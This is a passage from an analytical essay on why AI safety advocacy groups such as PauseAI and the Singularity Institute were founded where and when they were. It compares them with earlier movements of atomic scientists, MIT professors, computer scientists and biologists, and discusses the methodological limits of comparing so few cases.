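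Twelve PauseAI chapters, none of them Indian, campaigned on the summit in India, and their supporters sent thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries. Individuals in India had already joined the hunger strikes of 2025, but without establishing a lasting group. South Korea also hosted a summit, in 2024, and had no PauseAI chapter two years later.

One likely reason is that PauseAI had few organisers in the region. Its training conferences and most of its chapters were in Europe, and it said it needed money to expand into Asia. An Indian volunteer could use the website but would have had little chance to work alongside an experienced organiser.

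Another possibility is that existing groups had taken up more immediate problems. The Internet Freedom Foundation in Delhi, for instance, campaigns against facial recognition and other threats to digital rights. People angry about AI could join it instead of starting a group about superintelligence. But this would not explain why the people most worried about extinction had no organisation of their own.

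India may also have small groups that publish in Hindi, Tamil or another Indian language and that English-language lists miss, but it seems to have had no well-known national organisation of this kind. This weakens the claim that hosting a summit is enough to produce one, since people there were free to organise and foreign activists were watching.

### Independent foundings and copies

An organisation is independent if local people chose its purpose and could have continued under their own name without the original group. It is a copy if they took an existing organisation's name and main demand. Independent founders can still borrow ideas, and almost all did.

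| Organisation | Evidence of outside influence | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI, Netherlands | Took its name from the 2023 pause letter | Independent |
| Campaign for AI Safety, Australia | Began in the same year as PauseAI and soon cooperated with it | Probably independent |
| CeSIA, France | Grew from a local student association | Independent, with ideas from an international network |
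| Concordia AI, China | Founder had ties to Oxford | Independent, with ideas passed on through personal contact |
| Stop AI, US | Founders left PauseAI over whether to break the law | Offshoot with its own strategy |
| PauseAI US | Shares PauseAI's name and demand but has separate leaders | Partly independent |
| PauseAI France, Germany and Kenya | Use PauseAI's name, positions and support | Copies |
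| PauseAI Belgium | Founders attended a PauseAI training conference | Copy |

Even the independent groups of 2023 do not provide completely separate evidence about why AI safety organisations emerge, because their founders were responding to the same new AI models and public warnings.

A national chapter can become more independent over time and start contributing ideas to the rest of its federation. PauseAI France, for example, has turned its campaign around the 2026 G7 summit into a kit that other chapters can use.

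## What earlier movements of scientists and citizens suggest

AI safety groups have copied and reacted to one another, so each new one adds little independent evidence about why such organisations emerge. Earlier movements over other dangerous technologies are better evidence. They suggest that the people who build a technology organise first, near where they work, and that other citizens organise later and often elsewhere. A plausible reason is that insiders learn about a danger early and already have colleagues who understand it, while most citizens act only when they think the danger might reach them.

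| Case | First organisers | Place | Time since they knew of the danger | Main resources | Visible harm by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic weapons, 1945 | Scientists who built the bomb | Chicago, Los Alamos and other project sites | Up to six years, under wartime secrecy | Contacts between sites, prestige | Yes, in Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| Military research, 1969 | Graduate students, then professors | Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | More than 20 years for nuclear weapons, about four for the war in Vietnam | University posts, prestige, student labour | Yes in Vietnam, but no nuclear war |
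| Computers in nuclear war, 1981–83 | Computer scientists | Palo Alto, California | Decades | Secure jobs, a company mailing list | No, only false alarms |
| Genetic engineering, 1974–75 | Molecular biologists | Asilomar, California | One or two years | Scientific authority | No |

### The atomic scientists

Some of the physicists who built the atomic bomb knew for years what it might do. Leo Szilard, who worked at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, helped warn President Roosevelt in 1939 that such a weapon was possible, and in the summer of 1945 he petitioned against using it. Garisto (2021), in *December 1945*, treats the petition as an exception, since most of the scientists supported the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki at first and felt remorse later.

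Atomic scientists organised within weeks of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Those at Los Alamos formed an association at the end of August 1945, about five weeks before Congress received the May-Johnson bill. The bill would have given a commission of soldiers and civilians control of atomic energy and punished breaches of secrecy with up to ten years in prison. Scientists in Chicago sent telegrams to Los Alamos, and those at Oak Ridge in Tennessee telephoned colleagues in New York. Scientists at Los Alamos were divided because their wartime director, Robert Oppenheimer, supported the bill. By the end of October, scientists at the four main sites had agreed to send representatives to Washington to meet senators three times a week. President Truman withdrew his support for the bill in November, and a rival bill that favoured civilian control became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

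The Federation of Atomic Scientists began that November and soon renamed itself the Federation of American Scientists. By its own account, its Washington headquarters coordinated local groups that had formed at universities and research sites. One was the Atomic Scientists of Chicago, which first published the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in December 1945. The University of Chicago Library's guide to the group's papers (2007) lists Szilard and the chemists Glenn Seaborg and Harold Urey as members.

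The bill therefore explains why the scientists went to Washington, but not why they began to organise. The end of the war and of some of its secrecy explains the timing better. The army had also unintentionally created their network by gathering so many scientists at a few sites. Some already had political experience from the American Association of Scientific Workers, which had opened its first chapter in Boston in 1938 and splintered as war approached. Many physicists also had a professional motive, because they thought the secrecy rules threatened their whole discipline.

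The movement soon weakened. In *Disrupting Science*, the sociologist Kelly Moore (2007) writes that by 1947 the government was using security laws and programmes against scientists. Within about two years, their organisations had either collapsed or begun to avoid anything that looked partisan. The Federation of American Scientists' *Our History* gives its membership as nearly 2,500 in 1948. This fits Moore's account if members kept paying their subscriptions while the federation became more cautious.

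### Why scientists at MIT formed a separate body

In the autumn of 1968, several physics students at MIT talked over dinner about what would happen if scientists refused to do research until the Vietnam War ended. They settled on a one-day stoppage. On 20 November three of them took a draft statement to Kurt Gottfried, a visiting professor, who rewrote it and showed it to other physicists. Murray Eden, an engineering professor who took part, gives this account in *March 4* (Allen, 1970).

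The final statement opposed the war, a planned missile defence system, and chemical and biological weapons. Eden counted 48 original signers, though the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Founding Document* (1968) gives 50. The sponsors included Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, and Joseph Weizenbaum, who had written an early chatbot.

The students and professors soon fell out. The students thought many professors were timid, and the professors worried about damaging MIT. In January 1969 two students gave an interview to the *Boston Globe* without a professor present, and some signers thought the resulting article distorted their purpose. The organisers then divided the event between two bodies. Most of the students belonged to the Science Action Coordinating Committee, and the professors called their group the Union of Concerned Scientists, which held its first public event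 on 4 March.

Moore's research helps to explain why scientists would set up a body of this kind when they already had universities and professional associations. Moore (1993), in *Doing good while doing science*, compared the Union of Concerned Scientists with two other public-interest science organisations of the period. She found that the founders' political commitments had come into conflict with their profession's demand for objectivity and neutrality. She gave three causes for this tension:

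- The political climate became more liberal in the 1950s and 1960s, so it was safer for scientists to speak.
- Protesters accused science of helping to make war possible.
- People on the left encouraged one another, and even expected one another, to combine their politics with their professional work.

A separate organisation let scientists present themselves as socially responsible without requiring the whole profession to agree. In *Disrupting Science*, Moore adds that the founders she studied already belonged to universities, religious groups or political organisations where people were questioning the profession's role. Activists who were not scientists supplied many of the moral arguments.

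Events at MIT fit this explanation well. According to Eden, critics of the stoppage mainly said it was improper for scientists to stop work, or that the campaign would divide the faculty over something unrelated to education. These objections were not directly about the war. The protests also came before the scientists' organisation. In November 1967, several hundred students had held a sit-in against recruiters from Dow Chemical, which made napalm. The insiders at MIT were therefore following a public movement that was already large.

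Moore's explanation is less useful for understanding why the Union of Concerned Scientists lasted. Professors in the Boston area formed a loose group in 1961, which campaigned against fallout shelters but never became a membership organisation. Another, Group Delta, became inactive after a few meetings in 1968. The Union might have ended the same way. David Wright, one of its directors, told the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) that about 30 other universities held similar events on 4 March, but activity wound down as people returned to their classes. The Union grew in the 1970s, when the physicist Henry Kendall took up the safety of nuclear power stations.

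### Computer scientists against computerised war

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), like the Singularity Institute, began with an email list. In October 1981 Severo Ornstein and other researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center started an internal list for colleagues who feared nuclear war. People from nearby Stanford University joined the discussion. The group chose its name in the summer of 1982 and registered as a nonprofit early in 1983, according to *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020).

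Ornstein had worked on the American air defence system early in his career, so he had known for decades that the military relied on computers. More recent events help explain why CPSR was founded when it was. American warning computers falsely reported Soviet missile attacks in 1979 and 1980, and Ronald Reagan's election in November 1980 increased many people's fear of nuclear war. Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles, the Strategic Defense Initiative, became CPSR's best-known target, but he announced it in March 1983, too late to have caused the group's founding.

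The place is easier to explain. Most computer science research in the United States depended on military money, but people at the Xerox laboratory could work on computers without applying for it. Managers there neither supported nor threatened the activists. Elsewhere in the valley, employees of military contractors risked losing their security clearance, and chip companies dismissed workers who tried to organise unions. A major computing conference did refuse CPSR a booth, and some members lost professional opportunities. Even so, the activists at Xerox were insiders who could take the risk of speaking out, as the professors at MIT had been.

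CPSR copied its system of local chapters from Physicians for Social Responsibility, which had shown since the 1960s how members of a profession could use their expertise against nuclear war. New chapters first appeared in cities where computer professionals had strong ties to the Palo Alto group, so the organisation seems to have spread across the country through personal contact.

CPSR's members argued that the new weapons would contain software errors that nobody could find in advance. They also opposed military funding for AI, partly for this reason. They feared that leaders would trust machines that did not work, whereas AI safety groups mainly fear machines that work well but pursue the wrong goal. Some members also wanted to call the weapons immoral, but the technical argument was easier to defend because it drew on knowledge that generals and politicians lacked.

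As the Cold War ended, CPSR ran short of money and turned increasingly to privacy and other civil liberties. Stanford University Libraries' *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, Records, 1980-2007* (2025), a guide to CPSR's papers, dates the organisation's dissolution to 2013. CPSR, a group of computer scientists worried about dangerous technology, therefore still existed when three people in Atlanta founded the Singularity Institute, but there is no sign that it had any part in their plans.

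### Genetic engineering, from Asilomar to the supermarket

Molecular biologists acted unusually early, before gene splicing was known to have made anyone ill. Scientists first spliced foreign genes into bacteria in 1973, and in July 1974 Paul Berg and several colleagues publicly asked other researchers to postpone some of the riskier experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar on the Californian coast to agree on precautions. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued rules for the research it funded.

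The biologists did not found an advocacy organisation and probably had little need of one, because they could largely settle the rules with the agency that funded their work. The atomic scientists had to persuade Congress, which takes more people and a permanent office. A list of foundings may therefore omit insiders with a sympathetic funder, even when they have achieved more than many organisations do. Many of those who attended the Future of Life Institute's 2017 conference on AI at Asilomar hoped to repeat the biologists' success.

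Citizens objected to genetic research soon after Asilomar, before the European protests. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings on Harvard's plan for a genetics laboratory and temporarily stopped the riskier experiments in the city. Some of the objectors were scientists, including the Harvard biologist George Wald, who had spoken at MIT on 4 March 1969. The dispute arose near the research site because residents feared that something might escape from the laboratory.

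In Europe, a few organisations such as the German Green Party questioned genetic engineering in the 1980s, when most of the public had hardly heard of it. Modified crops began to arrive in 1996. In March of that year the British government acknowledged that people had probably caught a fatal disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease". In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep. Neither event involved modified crops, but BSE gave people a reason to distrust official assurances about food.

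Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to genetically modified food rose from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 46% to 65% in France. Environmental groups, consumer organisations, farmers and religious groups campaigned together, mostly through organisations that already existed. The main supermarkets removed modified ingredients from their own products, and from 1999 European governments blocked new approvals for several years. The protests were strongest far from the laboratories of Monsanto, the largest developer of modified crops, which was based near St Louis in the United States.

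### Do insiders organise first?

Insiders clearly acted first in two of the four cases. Manhattan Project scientists organised before any citizens' movement against the bomb, and biologists called for restraint before the residents of Cambridge did. At MIT and in Palo Alto, scientists joined existing causes. Students had been protesting against the war for years, and doctors had been campaigning against nuclear weapons since the 1960s.

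Public knowledge probably explains the difference, since insiders seem to go first when they know something that others do not. The bomb was secret until August 1945, and in 1974 few people outside biology had heard of gene splicing. By contrast, the public knew about the Vietnam War and, after 1945, nuclear weapons.

The geographical pattern is weaker than it looks. Scientists organised where they worked in three of the four cases, while the biologists gathered at a conference site. People usually organise with colleagues they see every day, so other professions would probably do the same. Citizens organised where they expected to be harmed, such as beside a laboratory in Cambridge or wherever shops sold modified food. Opponents of nuclear power, whose movements Kitschelt compared, often lived near a planned reactor. The idea that citizens organise away from the scientists therefore fits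 the European protests well but is a poor general rule.

AI safety does not fit the first part of the pattern. None of the three people who incorporated the Singularity Institute had a post at an AI laboratory. Yudkowsky wanted to build an AI, which makes him a kind of insider, but he lacked a professional scientist's colleagues and reputation. The institute was incorporated in 2000 in Atlanta, which was not a leading centre of AI research at the time. Researchers at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon University had far better access to the subject, and some of their colleagues had helped to found organisations to address other dangers.

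One likely reason AI researchers founded no organisations over superintelligence is that they had no alarming secret. The physicists of 1945 had seen the bomb work, while AI researchers in 2000 worked with programs that failed at simple tasks, which may have made the danger harder for them to take seriously. Anyone could read or write an argument that much more capable machines would be dangerous, so a mailing list was as good a place to develop it as a laboratory.

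Moore's three causes were also largely absent. In 2000, no large movement was accusing AI researchers of putting humanity at risk, and few people expected them to campaign about that risk alongside their work. Yudkowsky did not belong to a university department, so he did not have to reconcile his views with the norms of one, and he had no grant or academic reputation to lose. Being outside academia may have made it easier for him to found an institute, though it also made it harder to persuade scientists to listen.

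Moore's explanation fits the years after 2014 better, when established scientists such as Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark became involved. The Future of Life Institute gave scientists a way to call for restraint without asking their universities to take a position. By then, the Singularity Institute had existed for well over a decade. A few outsiders organised first in AI, academics followed, and protest groups appeared last.

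Counting everyone in the technology world as an insider would make the pattern fit the internet entrepreneur Brian Atkins, but the pattern would then no longer predict much about who acts first or where. The definition would cover millions of people, most of whom knew nothing about AI research.

The second part of the pattern fits AI somewhat better. PauseAI appeared nearly 23 years after the Singularity Institute, in a country without a leading AI laboratory, much as mass opposition to modified crops in Europe came about 21 years after Asilomar. However, most of PauseAI's first members had a background in AI safety or worked in technology, so they were not typical citizens. Some of its supporters also protested outside AI laboratories in London and San Francisco. If AI escapes human control, nowhere will be especially safe, so no town faces a particular risk in the way that a town beside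 a nuclear reactor does. Protesters therefore have good reason to go wherever the companies, their customers or their regulators are.

### Organising before the harm

Each of these cases differs from AI safety in a way that could explain why people organised. The atomic scientists' weapon had already destroyed two cities, so they did not need to convince anybody that it worked. People at MIT organised during a war that was killing people every day, and students could be drafted to fight in it. CPSR's members could point to thousands of real warheads. Critics disputed how likely a computer error was, but few doubted how destructive a nuclear war would be. In Europe, genetically modified food was already in the shops, and worried customers could refuse to buy it.

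The worst harm that AI safety groups predict has not occurred, and experts disagree about whether it can. So even if the shock of Hiroshima explains the atomic scientists' movement, a similar shock cannot explain the emergence of the Singularity Institute.

AI safety advocates can reply that people have often organised over a harm that had not yet happened. CPSR and the doctors it imitated wanted to prevent a nuclear war. In *Founding Document*, Gottfried (1969) wrote that the Union of Concerned Scientists was mainly concerned with threats to human survival. He divided these into the arms race, which was already under way; changes to the climate and natural environment, which he thought imminent; and dangers "beyond the horizon", such as genetic manipulation. Scientists first put foreign genes into bacteria four years later.

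The reply is right about nuclear war, but Hiroshima had already shown a small version of what campaigners feared. Szilard's petition and the Asilomar meeting are closer parallels to the early warnings about AI, because both times scientists acted without a previous disaster of the same kind. Neither produced a lasting advocacy organisation. Gottfried listed genetic manipulation among other concerns, but his group focused mainly on problems that were already visible. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots formed before armies had the weapons it most feared, but it could draw on long experience of landmines and other arms.

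Compared with these cases, the Singularity Institute was unusual in being a permanent organisation focused on a technology that did not exist. This is less surprising given that it originally aimed to build a superhuman AI, since people often set up organisations to build things that do not exist yet.

The European protests against genetically modified food are better evidence about the AI safety groups of 2023. Opposition grew quickly once the food was on sale and people had lost confidence in the authorities, although nobody had shown that eating it made people ill. A mass movement can therefore form without visible harm. ChatGPT similarly brought AI into many people's lives before any catastrophe.

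The comparison with food is limited, however, because a shopper who avoided modified soya also avoided the risk that worried her, and supermarkets lost sales if they ignored her. Someone who stops using a chatbot would be in as much danger from a superintelligent AI as everyone else. AI is more like nuclear war, which consumers can't avoid by changing what they buy. CPSR's members had an advantage in arguing about nuclear war, because they could read the military's plans for a particular system and explain where its software was likely to fail. In 2000 there was no superhuman AI whose plans people could examine in the same way.

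## What a comparison of so few cases can show

Historians know about the atomic scientists and the founders of the Singularity Institute because these people organised. Others who shared their worries but did nothing left few records, which makes it hard to say what set the organisers apart. It is even harder because AI safety organisations are few and linked to one another.

### Studying only the places where organisations arose

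*How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) describes a common mistake in comparative politics. A researcher who wants to know why some countries grew rich quickly studies only those countries and treats whatever they have in common as the cause. Countries that stayed poor may have the same features, so the researcher has only half of the information needed.

Geddes's main example was the belief that controlling workers helps an economy grow. Scholars had noticed that Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico all restrained their trade unions while growing fast. She scored developing countries from 1, where unions were free and strikes fairly frequent, to 4, where unions were illegal, the state controlled them completely, or workers faced severe violence. She compared these scores with economic growth from 1960 to 1982. Among East Asian countries, repression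 accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. In a much larger sample of developing countries, it accounted for 7%, and the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly. East Asian economies had grown unusually fast, so choosing countries from that region was almost the same as choosing fast growers.

In Atlanta, Oxford, Cambridge and Boston, people who were already discussing advanced technology went on to found an organisation. These four cases cannot show that such groups tend to produce organisations, because nobody has counted the cities where a similar group talked for years and founded nothing.

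Some people who raised the problem but founded nothing are easier to find. Timelines Wiki lists the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humanity needed to make, if it were docile enough to control. It also lists the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who described the difficulty of controlling such machines in a 1979 book, and the legal scholar Richard Posner, who discussed the danger in *Catastrophe* (2004). There is no sign that any of them started an organisation to address it. All three had more professional standing than Yudkowsky, so neither the idea nor professional standing was enough to produce an organisation.

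Geddes applied the same check to Theda Skocpol's theory that foreign military threats lead to revolutions. She looked at Latin American countries that had the social structure the theory required, and counted a threat only if a country lost a war and was invaded or lost territory. Seven such defeats were not followed by a revolution within twenty years. Bolivia's defeat in 1935 was, but Mexico and Nicaragua had revolutions without a defeat. Historians of AI safety could test trigger events the same way, by listing every event that alarmed people about AI, regardless of what followed. The list would include AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and OpenAI's decision in 2019 to withhold the full version of its GPT-2 model, neither of which is known to have led to a protest group.

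A study can also mislead because of when it stops. The economist Albert Hirschman argued from Chile's history up to 1961 that rival groups would in time learn to control inflation. Inflation had fallen from 84% in 1955 to 10% in 1961, but Geddes found no sign of lasting improvement through 1972. A historian of AI safety who stopped in 2022 would have found institutes and funders but no protest groups, and might have concluded that the subject was too technical for street demonstrations. A history that stops in October 2026, soon after several alarming incidents, may make the protest groups look more durable than they are.

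Geddes still thought that studies of successful cases were ideal for working out how something happened and for suggesting causes that others could test. The amount of bias also depends on the question. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, warns that debates about the problem sometimes stall over misunderstandings about the dependent variable, the outcome to be explained. If the outcome is the founding of any AI safety organisation, all eighteen organisations listed earlier are examples of it, so comparing them with one another cannot explain it. Comparing PauseAI with the older institutes becomes informative if the outcome is instead the founding of a protest group, because most of the eighteen are not protest groups.

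### Groups that copied one another

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of customs in many societies. Francis Galton objected that some of the societies might have copied their customs from a common source. Societies that borrowed a custom from their neighbours, or inherited it from the same ancestors, do not provide separate evidence about why the custom exists. This is now known as Galton's problem. According to *Linguistic Diversity and Traffic Accidents*, a paper on statistical studies of culture, two unrelated traits are likely to be more strongly correlated if both spread geographically.

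PauseAI named chapter leaders in twelve countries in early 2026. A researcher looking for shared national conditions that produced a protest group would probably find that many of these countries have effective altruist societies at their universities. That correlation might appear even if the societies had no effect on whether anyone started a chapter, because students who read English and use international online forums could have picked up effective altruism and PauseAI separately.

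In *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023) reviewed the 100 most-cited cross-national studies of economic development and values and found that few controlled for links between countries. Their simulations suggested that most of the usual corrections for these links were insufficient.

A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how much information copying removes. If *n* organisations fall into families of *m* members each, and ρ measures how alike the members of a family are, from 0 for no more alike than strangers to 1 for identical, they are worth this many independent cases:

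n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose that the eighteen AI safety organisations formed three families of six, linked by founders and donors, and that ρ was 0.5. They would then count as 18 / 3.5, or about five, independent cases. If ρ were 1, they would count as three. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured ρ for the real organisations. But Bostrom and Tallinn each had ties to more than one of these organisations, so a value near zero is unlikely.

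### Gaps in the record

Lists of organisations tend to leave out those that closed. Failure First's *AI Safety Organisations*, an online directory, has 117 entries across 16 countries and marks every entry as active. Some organisations must have failed in a field more than 25 years old, and the Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024. The directory's total is also a poor count of advocacy organisations because it includes companies, government bodies, websites and at least one duplicate. More than a dozen entries carry a note that the organisation's safety mission may need verification.

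Counting only surviving groups can make a condition look like a cause of founding when it affected only survival. Suppose having a donor makes no difference to whether people start a group, and ten groups start with a donor and ten without. Eight of the funded groups and two of the unfunded ones last long enough to enter a directory. A historian who relies on the directory will find that 80% of the listed groups had a donor and may conclude that money led people to found them.

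Language and editorial choices cause further gaps. Timelines Wiki's chronology is more selective for the years after 2000, where it concentrates on commentary that was notable or had influenced particular communities. It also includes most of Open Philanthropy's grants for AI safety. It therefore covers one American foundation in detail but could easily miss a small donor in Warsaw or a group that publishes only in Korean. Using it to judge how much money mattered is likely to favour the resource explanation.

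Groups that write their own history are also over-represented. Yudkowsky published his plans and posted to public mailing lists, so historians can date some of his decisions to the day, but almost nothing is known about how PauseAI's Kenyan chapter began. Founders may simplify their history, as PauseAI does when it calls its Brussels protest its first.

Some of these gaps would be fairly easy to fill. Registries keep records of dissolved charities, archives hold copies of old websites, and funders know whose applications they rejected. The rejected applications would be especially useful, because some came from people who tried to found an organisation and could not.

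### More explanations than cases

Even a complete list would cover few countries, and they differ in many ways. The table below codes five of them on four conditions as of mid-2023. The coding is illustrative, and several entries are open to dispute. For instance, Britain is coded "no" for donors because Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, two important supporters of its institutes, were based abroad.

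| Country | Major AI laboratory | Large resident donor | Existing network | Political opening | Known home-grown advocacy organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Netherlands | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| India | No | No | No | No | No |

Four yes-or-no conditions allow 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. Each of the five countries has a different one, so eleven are unobserved, which is the fewest possible with five countries.

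Two rival explanations fit all five countries. People may start organisations where a network of people worried about AI already exists, or where the government has taken up the subject. Both conditions held in three of the countries and neither held in the other two, so the table cannot show which one mattered. Eleven other combinations of conditions were not observed in any of the five countries, and an explanation can predict either outcome for each of them without contradicting the table. In total, 2¹¹ = 2,048 different rules fit the five countries.

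The table can rule out explanations only tentatively. A major laboratory, for example, seems to be neither necessary, since the Netherlands had none, nor sufficient, since South Korea had one. According to Lieberson's *Small N's and big conclusions*, this kind of reasoning, which goes back to the philosopher John Stuart Mill, assumes that causes always have their effects, that researchers measure everything correctly, that there is only one cause, and that causes do not interact. Lieberson considered these assumptions unrealistic for most social processes.

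These assumptions are unrealistic for AI safety too. If hosting a summit raised the chance of a founding from 2% to 10%, most host countries would still have no new organisation, so the lack of one in India would not refute the theory. Measurement is also uncertain. South Korea's parliament was considering a bill on AI in 2023, and counting it as a political opening would change the country's "no" to a "yes", which would rule out the political explanation but not the network explanation. A single cause is unlikely, because the Oxford institute depended on a large gift while PauseAI started without a sponsor. Causes can also interact, as the network and the money probably did in Atlanta.

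The Dutch "yes" for an existing network is also weak because it rests partly on the Existential Risk Observatory, which is itself an advocacy organisation. Using it to explain why the Netherlands had such organisations would be circular. Researchers would need a separate measure of the network, such as where the subscribers to a mailing list lived.

Looking at the same countries in other years helps to separate the two explanations. In 2000 the United States had a network but no political opening on AI, and an organisation appeared anyway. South Korea and India later hosted summits, but no home-grown protest group is known to have formed as a result. These facts favour the network explanation. However, the American founding is one of the cases that first suggested that explanation, so it is a weak test.

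### Starting from communities at risk

A better design is to choose places where people had a reason to organise and then check whether they did. McAdam and Hilary Boudet used it to study 20 American communities facing proposals for large energy projects, such as terminals for liquefied natural gas. Federal rules required a formal review of each project because of its environmental risks. McAdam and Boudet chose the communities on that basis, whether or not anybody there had protested.

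McAdam reported in *What Do We Know About Movement Emergence and Success?* that only one of the 20 communities had produced an opposition movement, which was short-lived and mild. Of the 28 protests, 24 took place in that community, and none involved arrests, injuries or property damage. In almost a third of the communities, people came to welcome the project as a source of jobs. McAdam wrote the paper for the Sabin Vaccine Institute's *Meeting the Challenge of Vaccine Hesitancy* (2020), a report by a group that hoped to encourage grassroots support for vaccination. He wanted to warn the group that sustained movements are very rare.

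The result depends heavily on what counts as a movement. *To Act or Not to Act*, an article on the 20 communities, counts ten with movements, probably under a looser definition, which raises the apparent rate from 5% to 50%. Lists of AI safety organisations have the same problem, since a Discord server with five active members might or might not be counted as a newly founded organisation.

*Explaining Variation in the Level of Opposition to Energy Projects* (McAdam and Boudet, 2012) tries to explain the differences between communities by looking for "recipes", or combinations of conditions that went with more or less opposition. It uses fuzzy sets, which allow a community to have a condition to some degree. This would suit a country like South Korea, where it is hard to say whether there was a political opening. In their book, *Putting Social Movements in their Place*, McAdam and Boudet criticise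 their field for concentrating on successful struggles, which makes movements seem more common and more important than they are.

Researchers could study AI safety in a similar way, but they would need another way to choose places, because an uncontrollable AI would threaten every town. They might take every university that had an effective altruist society in 2015, or every city where a leading AI company had an office at the start of 2023, and record where an advocacy organisation formed within five years. Researchers could use the list of company offices to test whether living near the laboratories discourages protest, which the contrast between Utrecht and San Francisco can only suggest.

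Even 20 places would be a small sample. If only one of them produced an organisation, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from well under 1% to about 25%, and that single case would not show which of the place's features mattered.

### A model of first foundings

A discrete-time hazard model uses years as well as places. For each country *i* and year *t*, it estimates *h(i,t)*, the probability of a first founding in that year if there has been none before:

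log [h(i,t) / (1 − h(i,t))] = a + b·x(i,t)

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a first founding. On the right, *x* is a condition that may change from year to year, such as whether the country is hosting a summit. The constant *a* is the log-odds when *x* is zero, and *b* is how much they change when *x* rises by one. If *b* is 0.7, the condition roughly doubles the odds. Each country stays in the data until its first founding, or until the end if it has none, so countries without a founding contribute all their years to the estimates.

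Suppose a researcher follows 50 countries from 2000, each through the year of its first founding or through 2025 if it has none. The eighteen organisations provide five first foundings: the United States in 2000, the United Kingdom in 2005 and, provisionally, the Netherlands in 2021, Australia in 2023 and France in 2024. This gives 1,248 country-years, but no organisation appeared in 1,243 of them. Any estimate from these data would be imprecise, because precision depends mainly on the number of foundings.

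A hypothetical example shows how fragile the estimate would be. If a strong network was present in 150 of the country-years, and three of the five foundings happened in them, the odds of a founding would be about 11 times higher with a network, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9 to 67. If another historian judged that one of those three countries had no strong network in its founding year, the estimate would drop to about 5, with an interval from 0.8 to 30. That interval includes an odds ratio of 1, which means no effect, so one disputed judgement about one country would change the conclusion.

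Adding variables makes the problem worse. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten events per variable. Statisticians disagree about the exact number, but five foundings are few even for one variable. For some variables, the usual method would never settle on an estimate. All five first foundings took place in democracies, for example, so increasing *b* for democracy would always improve the fit.

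Copying also violates the simple model's assumption that foundings are independent of each other given *x*. A researcher could add a variable for earlier foundings abroad, but would need more foundings to estimate its effect. Dividing countries into cities would help only if founders in different cities had decided separately.

### Weighing evidence about one founder

With so few foundings, historians can learn more from a close study of each one. Process tracing is the weighing of evidence from within a single case to judge between explanations of it. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, set out a way of doing this with probabilities, which they treat as rational degrees of belief based on limited information. The central rule is:

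posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how strongly a historian favours one explanation over another before seeing a piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of finding that evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the second is true. The two explanations must exclude each other, so "the event mattered" and "her friends mattered" can't be used as the pair, because both could be true.

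In an invented example, a founder starts a protest group three weeks after an AI system causes an accident. One explanation is that she would not have started it that year without the accident, and the other is that she would have done so anyway. A historian who thinks the second explanation is twice as likely begins with odds of 0.5 for the first, and then finds two pieces of evidence.

| Evidence | Probability if the accident was needed | Probability if she would have acted anyway | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards |
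|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her founding statement mentions the accident | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Her messages first mention a group two days after the accident | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 4.5 |

The statement raises the historian's belief that the accident was needed only from 33% to 43%, because almost any founder would mention a recent accident. The messages raise it to 82%. If, instead of the messages, the historian had found a plan for the group dated two months before the accident, with a probability of 0.05 if the accident was needed and 0.5 if it was not, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.1 and the belief would have fallen to 7%. To multiply the ratios, the historian must judge each new piece of evidence in light of the evidence already counted. Otherwise, an interview reported in two newspaper articles would count twice.

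A more sceptical historian might start with odds of one to nine. The statement and the messages would raise those to even odds. The two historians would still disagree, but they could see that this was because they had started from different odds. Critics may object that the probabilities are guesses and that decimals make them look scientific. Bennett (2022) accepts in *A Seminal Achievement* that many scholars will prefer to reason informally, but argues that the explicit method clarifies the logic they already use and helps them avoid mistakes.

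The example also shows which records are worth looking for. A founder's public explanation is usually weak evidence, since people tend to cite whatever is in the news, while a dated private message can be strong evidence. A dated public document can be just as useful. Yudkowsky's plan, for example, rules out Bill Joy's essay as his motive because the essay came later. Even a confident answer about one founder would not show how often accidents lead people to start groups. To find that out, researchers would have to trace every known founding and as many failed attempts as they could find.

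### How much was chance?

McAdam concluded from the energy study that collective action is rare and depends on how particular groups interpret their situation. He also described a 1982 experiment in which the sociologists William Gamson, Bruce Fireman and Steven Rytina paid 33 groups to discuss the case of a petrol station owner in dispute with an oil company. As each session went on, it became obvious that the organisers were trying to get statements that would help the company. Slightly fewer than half of the groups resisted, although all faced the same injustice.

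A general theory cannot predict small differences, such as who happens to speak up first in a room, so for practical purposes they count as chance. They affect where and exactly when an organisation is founded more than whether one is founded at all. Suppose that 5,000 people are worried enough about AI to start a protest group, and that each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of doing so in any month, which gives an average of one new group a month. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one group is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63%, after one month and about 95% after three. A group would probably appear soon, even though nobody could predict who would start it.

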